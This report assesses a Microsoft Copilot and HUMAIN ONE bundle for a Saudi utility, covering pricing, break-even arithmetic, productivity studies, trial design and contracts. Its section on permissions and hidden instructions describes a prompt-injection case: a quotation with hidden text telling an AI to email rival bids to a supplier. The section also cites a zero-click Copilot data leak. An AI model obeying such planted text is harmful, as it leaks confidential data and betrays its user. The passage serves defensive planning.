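A language model can explain what a purchase order is, but not which of the utility's orders are late or what an engineer promised the supplier last week. Microsoft uses the name IQ for software that gives agents this kind of information, and now lists four parts: Work IQ, Fabric IQ, Foundry IQ and Web IQ.

Suppose a manager asks why a pump contract cost more this quarter. Work IQ covers emails, meetings, chats and files, so it could find the meeting in which engineers agreed to extra work. Fabric IQ holds the organisation's definitions of its business data, so the agent can look up which figure counts as the contract's cost. Foundry IQ would find the rule on contract changes in the approved procurement policy. Web IQ could search the public web for the price of steel.

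Work IQ searches by meaning as well as by exact words. It turns each passage into a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings, so a question about "sick leave" can find a document headed "medical absence". In a white paper on IQ, Microsoft also describes lists of synonyms that connect the words employees use to the right fields in a database. A Saudi company could try using these lists to link Arabic terms to a database with English labels.

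HUMAIN hasn't explained how HUMAIN ONE would use Work IQ, Fabric IQ or Foundry IQ. This could affect the bill, because Microsoft charges by use when other companies' agents reach Work IQ through its API. If HUMAIN ONE connects that way, a customer could pay usage charges on top of a licence. A quote for the bundle should state who pays these charges and whether the price includes the running costs of Fabric IQ and Foundry IQ.

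### Two products that do some of the same jobs

When HUMAIN launched HUMAIN ONE, it announced its own video meetings, executive assistant and office suite. Microsoft sells all of these already.

| Job | HUMAIN ONE | Microsoft 365 with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising meetings | HUMAIN Connect | Copilot in Teams |
| Managing email, calendar and tasks | HUMAIN Secretariat | Copilot in Outlook |
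| Writing documents | HUMAIN Workhub, planned for early 2026 | Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint |
| Research | HUMAIN Search | Researcher agent |
| Building agents | HUMAIN Code | Copilot Studio |
| Answering HR questions | Employee Support Manager | An agent the customer builds |
| Leave, payroll and expenses | Ready-made agents | Agents the customer builds or buys |
| Main language models | ALLAM | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic |

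A company that already uses Teams and Word gains little from a second set of these tools. HUMAIN ONE's distinctive feature is its ready-made agents that carry out business processes, particularly Saudi ones such as signing a contract with a government-certified signature. Copilot's is its access to the documents and conversations where most office work takes place.

The utility may not need to buy even the ready-made agents, because a Copilot licence lets employees build and use many kinds of internal agents in Copilot Studio at no extra charge. The white paper reports more than 200 connectors that bring outside data into Copilot and more than 1,600 for Microsoft's low-code tools. The utility's developers could therefore build a leave agent themselves. If that took 15 days at $300 a day, it would cost $4,500, plus upkeep. Over one year, that is about 38 cents a month for each of 1,000 employees.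 HUMAIN ONE can still be worth more than that if it covers dozens of processes and HUMAIN keeps up with changes in Saudi rules, but a single HR agent wouldn't justify a substantial monthly fee for every employee.

### Permissions and hidden instructions

Agents make information easier to find, including files that employees could always open but didn't know about. Suppose someone in the utility's HR department saved a salary spreadsheet in 2019 in a folder open to the whole company, and nobody noticed. When an engineer asks Copilot what shift supervisors earn, it answers from that spreadsheet.

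Microsoft promises that agents reach only the data their user may see. That promise holds in this example because the engineer had permission, but the permission was a mistake. Before switching on any agent, the utility should search for folders shared with everyone, starting with HR, legal and finance. It should also ask a few ordinary employees to try to find salaries, medical details and board papers through the agent.

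Microsoft's design checks permissions both when it builds the search index and when an agent retrieves data. If an employee leaves the payroll team on Sunday, the second check blocks their access to payroll data even if the index dates from Saturday.

HUMAIN ONE adds a second set of permissions. It reaches business systems through connections the customer sets up, and a connection may use a single account that can read every invoice. Requests from a clerk and from the finance director then reach the finance system under the same account, so HUMAIN ONE has to limit what each of them can see. Saejong Lee, who runs HUMAIN ONE, told Arab News that IT teams can set rules for access, data handling and agents from one screen. The utility would have to update those rules to match Microsoft's whenever someone changed jobs.

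Lee also described an HR agent and a finance agent exchanging information automatically under rules the customer sets. A finance agent that pays travel claims needs the dates of an absence but not the reason. If the HR agent passes on the whole leave record, an accounts clerk with no access to the HR system could learn about a colleague's surgery.

Instructions hidden in documents are harder to stop. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a document as if it were the user's instruction. For example, a supplier could send a quotation with a line in white text on a white background that tells any AI reading it to look up the rival bids and email them to the supplier. If a procurement officer asks for a summary of the quotation, an agent that can read the other bids and send email might follow the hidden instruction.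 Permission checks wouldn't prevent this, because the officer is allowed to do both. In 2025, the security company Aim Security showed that one crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but the underlying weakness affects language models in general.

This attack needs text from an outsider, access to private data and a way to send the data out. A bundle that reads incoming mail and also acts in finance and procurement could combine all three. To separate them, the utility should give the agent that reads suppliers' files no power to send messages or make payments, and the agent that makes payments should accept only structured fields such as an invoice number and an amount.

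A person should approve payments, messages to outsiders and changes to bank details, and should see the actual recipient and amount, not the agent's summary of them. If a clerk has to approve 200 trivial actions a day, the clerk will soon stop reading them. HUMAIN's plans for certifying agents and its HUMAIN Eye software may help, but the announcements include no detection rates. The utility should run its own test by planting hidden instructions in Arabic and English and checking whether the agent follows them.

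### What a licence costs

Since 1 December 2026, customers have no longer needed a Microsoft 365 subscription to buy Copilot. According to Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026), Microsoft has closed the old add-on licence to new orders, but existing customers can renew it or change the number of licences. RBC-Ukraine's *Copilot для бізнесу більше не прив'язаний до Microsoft 365* reports that larger organisations still pay $30 per user a month. A company with up to 300 users pays $21, or $18 in the first year if it signs up before the end of December.

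Customers who buy Copilot alone don't get Work IQ, which still requires Microsoft 365. A company that uses Google's office software could buy Copilot for less than before, but it would miss a large part of what HUMAIN proposes to combine. The cost of the bundle therefore includes Microsoft 365 unless the company already pays for it.

Microsoft 365 E7, the top of Microsoft's range, went on sale in May 2026 at $99 per user per month. It combines the E5 office suite, Copilot, the agent management tool Agent 365, and extra software for controlling identities and access. *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* (Foley, 2026) lists the separate prices as $60 for E5, $30 for Copilot and $15 for Agent 365. Those three come to $105 even without the extra software, so E7 is cheaper for a customer who needs them all.

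For one million users, the target HUMAIN set for its bundle, a year of Copilot at list price would cost

$$1{,}000{,}000\times \$30\times 12=\$360\text{ million},$$

and a year of E7 would cost

$$1{,}000{,}000\times \$99\times 12=\$1.188\text{ billion}.$$

Neither figure includes HUMAIN ONE, and neither is a revenue forecast, since large customers negotiate. Microsoft has reason to be flexible, because only about 3% of its more than 450 million business users were paying for Copilot in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft launches new US$99 per month AI-focused software bundle*. US list prices are also only a guide for a Saudi buyer. When Microsoft (2025) announced higher prices for its office suites from July 2026, it said it would adjust them for some local markets.

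The licence also doesn't cover everything Copilot can do. According to Microsoft's price page, *Flexible Copilot plans for every organization*, the licence includes chat and help inside Word or Outlook, but Microsoft charges by use for Cowork, Code and Autopilot, which take on longer pieces of work. Administrators can set spending limits, and it would be sensible to set them before a pilot begins.

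### The break-even

An employee who costs $25 an hour has to gain

$$\frac{\$30}{\$25}\times 60=72\text{ minutes}$$

of useful work a month to cover a Copilot licence. That is less than four minutes a working day, or 0.75% of a 160-hour month. The cost per hour should include benefits and overheads as well as salary.

| Purchase | Monthly price | Minutes at $10 an hour | Minutes at $25 | Minutes at $50 |
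|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Business, up to 300 users | $21 | 126 | 50 | 25 |
| Copilot, larger organisations | $30 | 180 | 72 | 36 |
| Moving from E5 to E7 | $39 | 234 | 94 | 47 |
| E7 for a customer with no office suite | $99 | 594 | 238 | 119 |

Wages across the Middle East and Africa vary far more than Microsoft's dollar prices. For a clerk in Cairo or Nairobi who costs $5 an hour, Copilot has to save six hours of work a month to cover its price. A deal that pays for itself in a bank's Riyadh offices can therefore easily lose money in the bank's back office abroad.

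Training raises the break-even in the first year from 72 minutes a month to 92. Four hours of training at $25 an hour costs $100, or $8.33 a month over the year.

Each extra $10 a month for HUMAIN ONE would require another 24 minutes of saved time. Suppose its agents save an employee ten minutes on each of two HR requests in a month. Those 20 minutes are worth $8.33, so a fee of $10 for every employee would lose money unless the HR department saved time too. HUMAIN plans to offer per-user licences, usage-based billing and prepaid computing capacity. Usage-based billing would probably suit people who only ask about their leave, while fixed licences would probably suit HR and finance staff who would use the agents all day.

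### What studies of Copilot have found

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is the study most directly relevant to whether the bundle pays. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms recruited 7,137 employees for the study, and a random half of them received Copilot. Microsoft's software recorded how long people spent on email, documents and meetings for six months. Because licences were assigned at random, differences between the groups are unlikely to come from enthusiasts choosing Copilot.

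Employees with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the comparison group. This average includes the 10% who never used their licence, so it is the right figure for a buyer, who pays for those licences too. Among people who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks because they had been given it, the reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. They may also have finished documents 5 to 25% faster, but their time in meetings did not change.

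A saving of 1.3 hours a week comes to 5.6 hours, or about 338 minutes, a month. At $25 an hour, the licence pays for itself if employees turn 72 of those minutes, or 21%, into useful work. At $10 an hour, they would have to use 53% of the time saved. Below about $5.30 an hour, the time saved on email wouldn't cover the licence even if employees used every minute well.

The people in this experiment spent 11.7 hours a week on email before it began. If the proportion saved stayed the same, someone who spends three hours a week on email would save only about 20 minutes a week, or 87 minutes a month, which is barely above the break-even point. The utility should therefore start with its customer service and procurement staff and leave field engineers for later.

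How an employer introduces Copilot also seems to matter. The average employee used it in 41% of weeks, but firms ranged from 6% to 75%. At 6%, almost no licence would be worth its price. The firm an employee worked for explained 26% of the variation in use, while the employee's earlier work habits explained only 12%. Dillon and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, but they suggest training and management.

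Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, which also recruited the firms, but the randomisation and automatic records make the results more credible than a typical supplier's survey. The researchers recorded how people spent their time but not what they produced, which is a bigger limitation. The experiment also ended before Copilot gained agents and its newer models. Today's version may save more time, particularly on long tasks, but some of those tasks cost extra.

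British government results come mostly from users' own reports. In the last three months of 2024, a cross-government trial gave Copilot to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. Over a month of 20 working days, that is 520 minutes, about seven times the break-even. The trial had no randomly chosen comparison group.

The Department for Business and Trade, which took part in that trial, looked more closely and was more cautious. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), covers 1,000 licences, about 70% of which went to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. Licence holders were asked to keep a diary for a week, and 32% did. Of these, 72% were satisfied with Copilot. Most tasks went slightly faster, with the largest time savings in writing, but scheduling and making images took longer.

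The evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't show that productivity stayed the same, because they did not measure the department's output directly and the reports of no improvement from colleagues without Copilot came from a group of six.

At another British department, the Department for Work and Pensions, evaluators compared Copilot users with non-users. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports that users scored 0.56 points higher on job satisfaction, measured on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points higher on the perceived quality of their work. Managers had not assigned the licences at random, and nobody had surveyed the staff beforehand, so the users could already have been happier before they got Copilot.

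Research from 2026 adds more about use and opinions than about savings. *Generative AI in Knowledge Work* (2026) surveyed scientific and administrative staff twice, using the same questions. Both groups rated Copilot as useful each time. The administrators' ratings started higher, but the scientists' ratings rose significantly and the gap had closed by the second survey. This suggests that a buyer who surveys staff after two weeks could underrate Copilot for some jobs.

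*AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports, from Microsoft's own usage data, that between 82 and 89% of conversations in Copilot's chat are for work. This share doesn't measure whether employees get more work done with Copilot.

### Why saved minutes may not become output

Employees who report a time saving have to guess how long the task would have taken without Copilot. People are poor at this, and they tend to remember that Copilot drafted a report in a minute better than they remember the 15 minutes they spent correcting it. Volunteers who like the tool are also more likely to fill in a survey about it.

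The Department for Business and Trade corrected for part of this. If an employee discarded Copilot's result, or did a task only because Copilot was available, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. Suppose three drafts each take 10 minutes with Copilot and would have taken 30 without it. The simple saving is 60 minutes. If the employee throws one draft away, the corrected saving is

$$20+20-10=30\text{ minutes}.$$

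Even when the time saved is measured accurately, the employer may not benefit from it. An employee may spend the time writing a longer report that ten colleagues then have to read. A procurement officer may prepare a tender two days sooner, but it may still have to wait for the same monthly committee. Employees may also use the time to rest or to go home on time, which has value but doesn't pay for a licence unless it helps the employer keep staff.

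Automatic records don't rely on memory, but they can miss changes in how useful the recorded time is. In the field experiment, employees used Copilot most in Teams, yet their meeting time didn't change. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), suggests that better summaries could lead people to move more work into meetings as easily as to drop some meetings. Total meeting time could therefore stay the same while meetings became more useful. To find out whether they did, an employer has to measure finished work.

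### Arabic-speaking workplaces

The British findings come from offices that work in English, so they may not hold for offices that work in Arabic. Summarising or transcribing meetings was the most common use in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, with 234 of 1,424 recorded tasks. In Riyadh, the feature would have to transcribe people who switch between Najdi, Egyptian Arabic and English, and it could lose much of its value if the transcript is poor.

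Copilot could be worth more for other uses, such as writing in a second language. Employees of the British department who were not native English speakers reported significant benefits, including for their technical skills and career hopes. These were anecdotes from a few people, but many Gulf employees also write to suppliers and colleagues in English as a second language. A trial there should record the language of each task, because Copilot could be much better at English letters than at Arabic minutes.

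### A trial that could settle the question

The utility can test Copilot now and add HUMAIN ONE when HUMAIN offers it on Azure. It could choose 600 employees with similar desk jobs and assign their teams at random to three groups of about 200. Copilot Chat is the fair baseline for all three groups because employees with eligible Microsoft 365 plans already have it. This basic version of Copilot can draw on their inbox and calendar but uses only the files they include in a request.

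| Months | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Copilot Chat | Copilot Chat | Copilot Chat |
| 3–5 | Copilot | Copilot | Copilot Chat |
| 6–8 | Copilot and HUMAIN ONE | Copilot | Copilot Chat |
| From 9, if the results justify it | Both | Both | Copilot |

In months 3 to 5, comparing groups A and B with group C shows what Copilot adds. In months 6 to 8, comparing A with B shows what HUMAIN ONE adds, because both groups have had Copilot for the same time. Staggered access also makes the comparison group easier to accept, since its members may get access later. Assigning whole teams keeps colleagues who share meetings and documents in the same group.

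A comparison group matters because work changes for other reasons. Suppose group A's average time to close a customer complaint falls from 10.0 hours to 8.6 after it gets Copilot, while group C's falls from 10.2 to 9.7 because the summer peak has ended. The effect of Copilot is

$$(8.6-10.0)-(9.7-10.2)=-0.9\text{ hours},$$

not the 1.4 hours that a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest.

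The utility should write down its main measure before month 1, because managers who choose one after seeing the results can nearly always find something that improved. For complaint handlers, the measure could be cases closed per paid hour, with reopened cases subtracted so that quick but bad answers don't raise the figure. For HUMAIN ONE, it could be the staff time needed to complete an HR or purchasing request, including corrections. A survey would help show what annoys people, but it shouldn't decide the purchase.

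Even 600 people may be too few to detect the break-even itself. Suppose employees' output typically varies by 20% around the average. The smallest effect that a comparison of 400 people with 200 would detect four times out of five is about

$$2.8\times 20\%\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{400}+\frac{1}{200}}\approx 4.8\%.$$

That is nearly eight hours a month, against a break-even of 72 minutes. Adjusting for each person's output in months 1 and 2 might reduce it to about 3%, or a little under five hours. Assigning whole teams raises it again, because people in the same team tend to have good and bad months together. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore not show that Copilot fails to pay.

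The utility should look at the whole plausible range instead. If the range runs from 1% to 7%, even its lower end exceeds the 0.75% Copilot has to achieve, so buying makes sense. If it runs from −4% to 0.5%, the utility should stop. A range from −2% to 4% leaves the question open, and the utility could keep licences only in the teams that use Copilot most and measure those teams for longer.

Microsoft's list prices are for a one-year commitment, so 400 Copilot licences would cost $144,000 even though the trial lasts six months after the baseline. A buyer of this size should ask for a shorter term, and for HUMAIN ONE pricing that lets it drop that product in month 9 and keep Copilot.

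## Moving from pilot to production with forward deployed engineers

No published study shows that a supplier's embedded engineers make an AI project more likely to succeed. They could plausibly help, because managers often blame stalled projects on missing skills and poor fit with existing work, and an engineer on site can address both. But Microsoft earns more when customers use more of its cloud, and HUMAIN gains when they use ALLAM. A customer is safer if it chooses the use cases itself and signs a contract that ensures its own staff can run the finished system.

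### A job that began at Palantir

Palantir, a US company that sells data software to governments and businesses, invented the title "forward deployed engineer". *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?* dates it to about two decades ago, while Hollands (2026) gives 2011 in *Forward-deployed Job Titles*. Hollands says Palantir gave the title to engineers whose work mattered to customers but had little status inside software companies. Palantir also called them "Deltas", after the US Army's Delta Force.

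A forward deployed engineer builds something new with a product, while a support engineer mostly responds when it breaks. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, forward deployed engineers alternate between the customer's team and the team that develops the product. If three utilities need the same link to a billing system, the engineer can press for it to become a standard feature. A Palantir engineer quoted in LeMagIT's *Frontier Company* said in 2020 that the advantage over consultants was that most of the parts already exist, so nobody has to reinvent them for each client. But Jennifer Hamel of the research firm IDC told CIO Dive that the arrangement isn't so different from borrowing staff from a consultancy.

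AI start-ups began hiring forward deployed engineers in 2025, when customers needed help fitting models into their own systems. Job adverts for the role on Indeed rose from 643 in April 2025 to 5,330 a year later, according to Exponent's *What Is a Forward Deployed Engineer?* (2026). The largest suppliers followed between May and July 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS and Microsoft committed about $9 billion to such work, by the count in Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. Forrester says they did so because customers' organisations had come to limit sales more than the models did. Estrada and Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s next big bet isn’t on a model*, add reasons specific to Microsoft: Copilot's limited adoption, the billions spent on data centres, and investors' fears that AI companies would take its software business.

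### Microsoft's 6,000 people and HUMAIN's experts

On 2 July 2026 Microsoft announced Frontier Company, a unit with $2.5 billion and 6,000 industry and engineering experts who will work inside customers' organisations. *Microsoft Launches Its Own Forward Deployed Engineering Unit, the ‘Frontier Company’* (Foley, 2026) describes the unit, which isn't a separate company, as an apparent makeover of existing consulting and technical groups. Its 6,000 people include salespeople, and it's unclear whether the money is new. Tolomia (2026) reports that most of the staff already worked at Microsoft and that Microsoft plans to hire more.

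Microsoft's commercial business has more than 120 regional and national subsidiaries, so an even split would give each about 50 people. Saudi Arabia may well get more, but a mid-sized customer there could still wait a long time. Andrew Palmer, a technology chief at the US insurer Liberty Mutual, told CIO Dive that it was "very hard to compete" for Anthropic's attention.

Microsoft's named customers include Unilever, Novo Nordisk and the London Stock Exchange Group, where the engineers helped build a search tool for finance professionals. The most relevant to a Saudi buyer is Core42, a Gulf cloud company. On Microsoft's page for the unit, a Core42 executive says the engineers helped define the intellectual property behind its sovereign public cloud. As a technology company, though, Core42 could probably maintain such a system more easily than a ministry. The page gives no costs or measured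 savings for any customer.

HUMAIN's August release doesn't mention Frontier Company. Microsoft has also advertised for forward deployed engineers in its Microsoft 365 engineering team, to speed up Copilot adoption (Microsoft's *Senior Forward Deployed Engineer*). A buyer should ask which group the engineers assigned to it would come from, because someone who knows Copilot well may know little about hosting a model in Foundry.

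HUMAIN says it will contribute "applied engineering capabilities". Its staff presumably know ALLAM's weak points and could write Arabic instructions and check answers in Saudi dialects. The joint work also covers other Microsoft technologies, so some HUMAIN staff may join projects that don't use ALLAM. That may be fine if they test Arabic well, but the customer should know each person's role.

### The four stages on one project

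The first stage in HUMAIN's plan is finding valuable use cases. The customer has to supply people who do the work, figures on how long it takes, and a manager with the authority to reject proposals. Suppose the Saudi utility handles 3,000 billing complaints a month at 25 minutes each, and its press office writes 20 speeches a month at three hours each. An agent that cuts eight minutes from each complaint saves 400 hours a month, nearly seven times the 60 hours it would save by writing every speech unaided. By the end of this stage, the utility should have a short ranked list of options, including cheaper fixes that need no AI, with a baseline for each. Starting the list from products ("Where could we use Copilot?") is an early sign of failure.

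The next step is to integrate the agent into existing work. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) argues that the most important deliverable is often the redesigned process, which defines which tasks the agent does, what it may decide, and where a person still checks. The customer supplies access to its systems and, just as important, the clerk who knows the exceptions. At the utility, that clerk might know that complaints from buildings with one shared meter always go to a field team, even though this isn't in any manual. By the end of this step, the agent should handle real complaints from start to finish in a test copy of the billing system. The integration has failed if clerks are pasting text between windows or following the old procedure alongside the new one, even if the agent writes well.

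To configure and optimise the agent, the engineers adjust its instructions, sources, model and permissions. They need graded examples from the customer, who must also decide which errors are tolerable, since a wrongly cancelled debt costs money but a late reply is only a nuisance. The stage should end with a version that passes tests on complaints the engineers have never seen, a record of every setting, and a known cost per complaint. The work is in trouble if the demonstration keeps improving but the score on unseen complaints doesn't, or if each fix breaks something else.

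To run the agent in production, the customer supplies a named owner, a running budget, trained staff and someone with authority to switch it off. The agent should have monitoring, written procedures for faults, and a tested way to return to the previous version. Failure can take months to show. It may appear as a third extension of the pilot, a drop in use once the engineers leave, or a small tariff change that has to wait for one of them to return.

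Microsoft advertises Frontier Company with the slogan "No pilots. Scale from day one." Building for real systems and real volumes from the start is sensible, but giving an untested agent every customer's complaint on the first day would be rash. The utility could begin with one team and expand only when the results stay good.

### Why pilots stall

In August 2025, news outlets reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing to produce a measurable return. The figure came from NANDA, an AI agent project linked to MIT. Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the 95% included companies that had never run a pilot. Of the organisations studied, 60% had investigated AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. The success rate among those that tried was therefore

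$$\frac{5\%}{20\%}=25\%.$$

Even that figure is very uncertain. NANDA's researchers interviewed 52 people and surveyed 153 others, and Wiblin infers that the 5% comes from the interviews alone. If so, about ten organisations ran a pilot and two or three succeeded. With three successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The study also defined success as a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a project that broke even counted as a failure. The researchers were developing agent software of the kind their report recommended.

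Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) adds that the chart behind the 95% failure figure has no explanation of its samples or how they relate to each other. The same chart shows a much higher rate of successful use, 40%, for general-purpose language models. The 95% figure doesn't belong in a business case, whether for or against.

Larger surveys still find a gap between pilots and production. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Only a quarter of organisations had moved at least 40% of their pilots into production, according to State of AI (2026), a website that summarises such research. In a survey by Bain, executives said 80% of generative AI uses met or exceeded expectations, but only 23% could tie them to new revenue or lower costs. Many companies may have useful tools but no baseline to prove it, which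 they could easily prevent by measuring performance before deployment.

Gartner's April 2026 survey of 782 IT infrastructure managers comes closest to explaining the failures. State of AI gives a success rate of 28%. According to Gartner (2026), 20% of projects failed, mostly because they were too ambitious or badly scoped. Among managers who had setbacks, 38% blamed lasting skills gaps and 38% blamed poor or scarce data. Those with successes mainly credited a good fit with existing work and executive support. These are the managers' own explanations, and IT departments may differ from a complaints office.

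Embedded engineers can supply skills and improve the fit, so the survey gives some indirect support for using them, but there is little direct evidence. Palantir's quarterly revenue rose 93% in a year to $1.94 billion (Fortune, 2026), which shows that customers will pay for its approach but not how their projects would have gone without it. Forrester reports that Uber sent 30 of its engineers to work inside finance, legal and HR, and that a financial report that had taken two days then took ten minutes. But these were Uber's own employees, and there was no comparison group.

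Gartner predicts that once a supplier's engineers leave, seven in ten enterprises will have to abandon the agent projects those engineers led, because the enterprises lack the skills to continue or can't afford the help (CIO Dive). This is a forecast rather than a measured failure rate, but it is the right risk to consider for an organisation that hires engineers because it has none of its own.

### Who should choose the use case

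Lane Shelton, an adviser at the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, told Foley that Microsoft gives away deployment to win customers and "the consumption meters are the payback". Microsoft would still have an incentive to increase consumption if it charged for the engineers, because a system that runs for years can bring in far more than their fees.

At the utility, employees could check their sick leave from a menu that needs no language model, but an engineer whose employer charges by use has little reason to suggest one. Using two suppliers doesn't solve this. HUMAIN's staff may favour ALLAM and Microsoft's may be happy with any model on Azure, but neither company gains from recommending Google's cloud or a simple web form.

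The argument for using Microsoft's engineers is that nobody else knows the products well enough. Foundry changes every few months, and an outsider could spend weeks on a fault that Microsoft's engineer can take straight to the developers. Microsoft also lets customers choose among models from several companies, and it needs projects that work if it wants renewals. These are good reasons to let its engineers build the system, but much weaker reasons to let them decide what to build, because that decision depends more on knowing the utility's work.

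An independent adviser could help with that decision. TBR's *Forward-deployed Engineers* argues that services firms could recommend a model and design without a supplier's conflict of interest. But Accenture, EY, KPMG and PwC are all partners in Microsoft's programme, so a buyer should ask any adviser what it earns from Microsoft or HUMAIN. The cheapest safeguard may be to require at least one alternative to every proposal, with a three-year running cost, and to have the utility's own staff choose.

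### What to put in the contract

Payment by the hour suits the first stage, when nobody knows what to build. After that, the utility can tie part of the fee to results. Mayer Brown suggests sharing the measured gain, and the billing complaints show how. At $25 an hour, each minute saved per complaint is worth

$$\frac{3{,}000}{60}\times\$25=\$1{,}250\text{ a month}.$$

The eight minutes saved are worth $10,000 a month. If the agent's usage charges are $3,000, the net gain is $7,000, and a half share would pay the supplier $3,500 a month for an agreed period. Without deducting the usage charges, the supplier would get $5,000 however much the agent cost to run, so the engineers would have no reason to choose a cheaper model. The contract must also specify the baseline, the data source, and what happens if the utility gives access to its systems late.

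Acceptance tests need enough cases that a weak agent is unlikely to pass by chance. If the pass mark is 19 correct answers out of 20, an agent that is right 85% of the time has about an 18% chance of passing. If the pass mark is 190 out of 200, the same agent would almost never pass.

Mayer Brown's advice is for integrators who don't supply the AI tools themselves. Microsoft would supply both the tools and the integration, so it would have less excuse to blame the platform when something fails. The utility should make one supplier responsible for the whole result, or have Microsoft and HUMAIN each accept responsibility for named parts, so that a bad Arabic reply doesn't lead to a dispute over whether the model or the connection caused it.

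Suppliers will usually want to keep ownership of the general code components they bring and reuse. The utility needs a lasting right to use and change those components, and ownership of what the engineers make specially for it. Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals* (2026) lists items that a clause on "software" could miss, such as prompts, test sets and search indexes. Ownership may also protect the utility less than expected, because under current US guidance, copyright doesn't cover material that AI generated without enough human authorship. Confidentiality terms therefore have to provide some of the protection.

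Microsoft promises that it won't use customers' data to train models "in ways that commoditize what differentiates them". That wording doesn't rule out other training. Thousands of real complaints in Najdi and Hijazi Arabic would also be valuable to HUMAIN. If the utility wants no training on its data, the contract should prohibit it for both companies and their subcontractors.

Handover should start while the engineers are still there. The software company PostHog uses a good test in *Working with customers*: a stranger on the customer's team should be able to pick up the work without asking for help. The utility could hold back the final payment until two of its employees have changed a tariff rule, run the tests, released the new version and rolled it back, with the supplier's engineers watching but not helping. This would prove much more than training that ends in a slide presentation.

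Morgan Lewis recommends planning for exit by working out what the customer would need if it had to change supplier in 90 to 180 days. The utility probably couldn't take ALLAM 34B with it, but it could take the prompts, logs, test results and written procedures. The contract should set rates for help during the move, keep the service running until the move is finished, and require written confirmation that the suppliers have deleted their copies. The utility has the most leverage before it signs. During the project, it can check the exit plan by running its test complaints through a second model.

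## Judging whether the partnership delivers

In early December 2026, most of what Microsoft and HUMAIN had promised could be confirmed only as plans. One promised date had passed, 20 September, when AI PC sales were due to start. Three months is too short to call the rest a failure. One million users for the bundle is the figure most likely to be quoted as proof of success. The companies could reach it with a few very large state contracts and a generous definition of "user", so the total matters less than who the users are and how often they use the product.

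### Where the promised items stand

Only the PC has a named seller. According to IlSoftware.it's *Il notebook Horizon Ultra sorprende* (2026), the company AlFalak was due to sell it to businesses with a three-year warranty. The table's entries for the other items come from what HUMAIN published at the LEAP fair.

| Promised item | Evidence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in Copilot that use ALLAM | HUMAIN, 31 August: "intent to enable" them | Planned; launch unconfirmed |
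| HUMAIN ONE and Microsoft 365 bundle | HUMAIN, 31 August: "intend to offer" | Planned; launch unconfirmed |
| Joint engineering projects | HUMAIN, 31 August: both companies' experts to support customers | Announced; no customer named in the release |
| HUMAIN AI PC | IlSoftware.it: on sale from 20 September through AlFalak | Date passed; sales unconfirmed |

An ALLAM agent in Copilot would be better evidence that the partnership is delivering if it ran on a newer ALLAM and came with a support contract. Developers can already try to build an agent with the 2024 model, the only version clearly available in Foundry, so one could appear in Copilot without any new work from HUMAIN.

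Microsoft has a track record in embedded engineering, though not with HUMAIN. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported completing more than 330 projects for 164 customers in a year of testing the approach. At that rate, joint work in Saudi Arabia could well have started since August without an announcement. The project count also doesn't show how many of the systems customers still use. To judge HUMAIN's part, readers can look for a named customer with a system in daily use and an account of what HUMAIN's staff contributed.

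The lack of an announced large customer for the bundle is weak evidence of a problem now, because suppliers often wait months to publicise a contract and some public bodies would rather they never did. It would be much stronger evidence by the middle of 2027, because HUMAIN announces deals often and would have good reason to publicise a large customer. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) lists announcements with Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm, Adobe and others from the first days of LEAP alone.

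### The AI PC

HUMAIN's announcement with Microsoft didn't name the PC model. At the same fair, HUMAIN and the chip company Qualcomm presented Horizon Ultra, a Windows laptop with the same sale date and the flagship of HUMAIN's Horizon line. It is almost certainly the PC, or one of the PCs, in the Microsoft announcement.

The laptop weighs 1.3 kilograms and has a 14-inch screen, 32 gigabytes of memory and a neural processing unit rated at 80 trillion operations a second. IlSoftware.it points out that this rating is theoretical and that the benefit depends on whether programs and models are written to use the chip.

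HUMAIN hasn't said whether ALLAM will run on the laptop. The 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, so it would fit in memory alongside Windows. ALLAM 34B takes up 68 gigabytes, which is too much, but compressing it to half a byte per parameter would shrink it to 17. That might just work, though probably slowly and with some loss of quality. A buyer who wants Arabic AI that works offline can check by asking for a demonstration with the Wi-Fi turned off.

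The processor is a Qualcomm Snapdragon, which uses the Arm design instead of Intel's. Most Windows programs run on it, some through a translation layer, but older drivers and security software may not. The utility from the earlier examples should try its meter-reading software and card readers on one laptop before ordering 500.

News coverage since mid-September doesn't appear to include any report of sales, but a distributor's shipment of a few hundred laptops to a ministry rarely makes the news. The target of one million PCs by 2030 is more worrying. HUMAIN would have to sell an average of about 19,500 a month from 20 September 2026 to the end of 2030, or about 25,400 a month if "by 2030" means by the start of that year.

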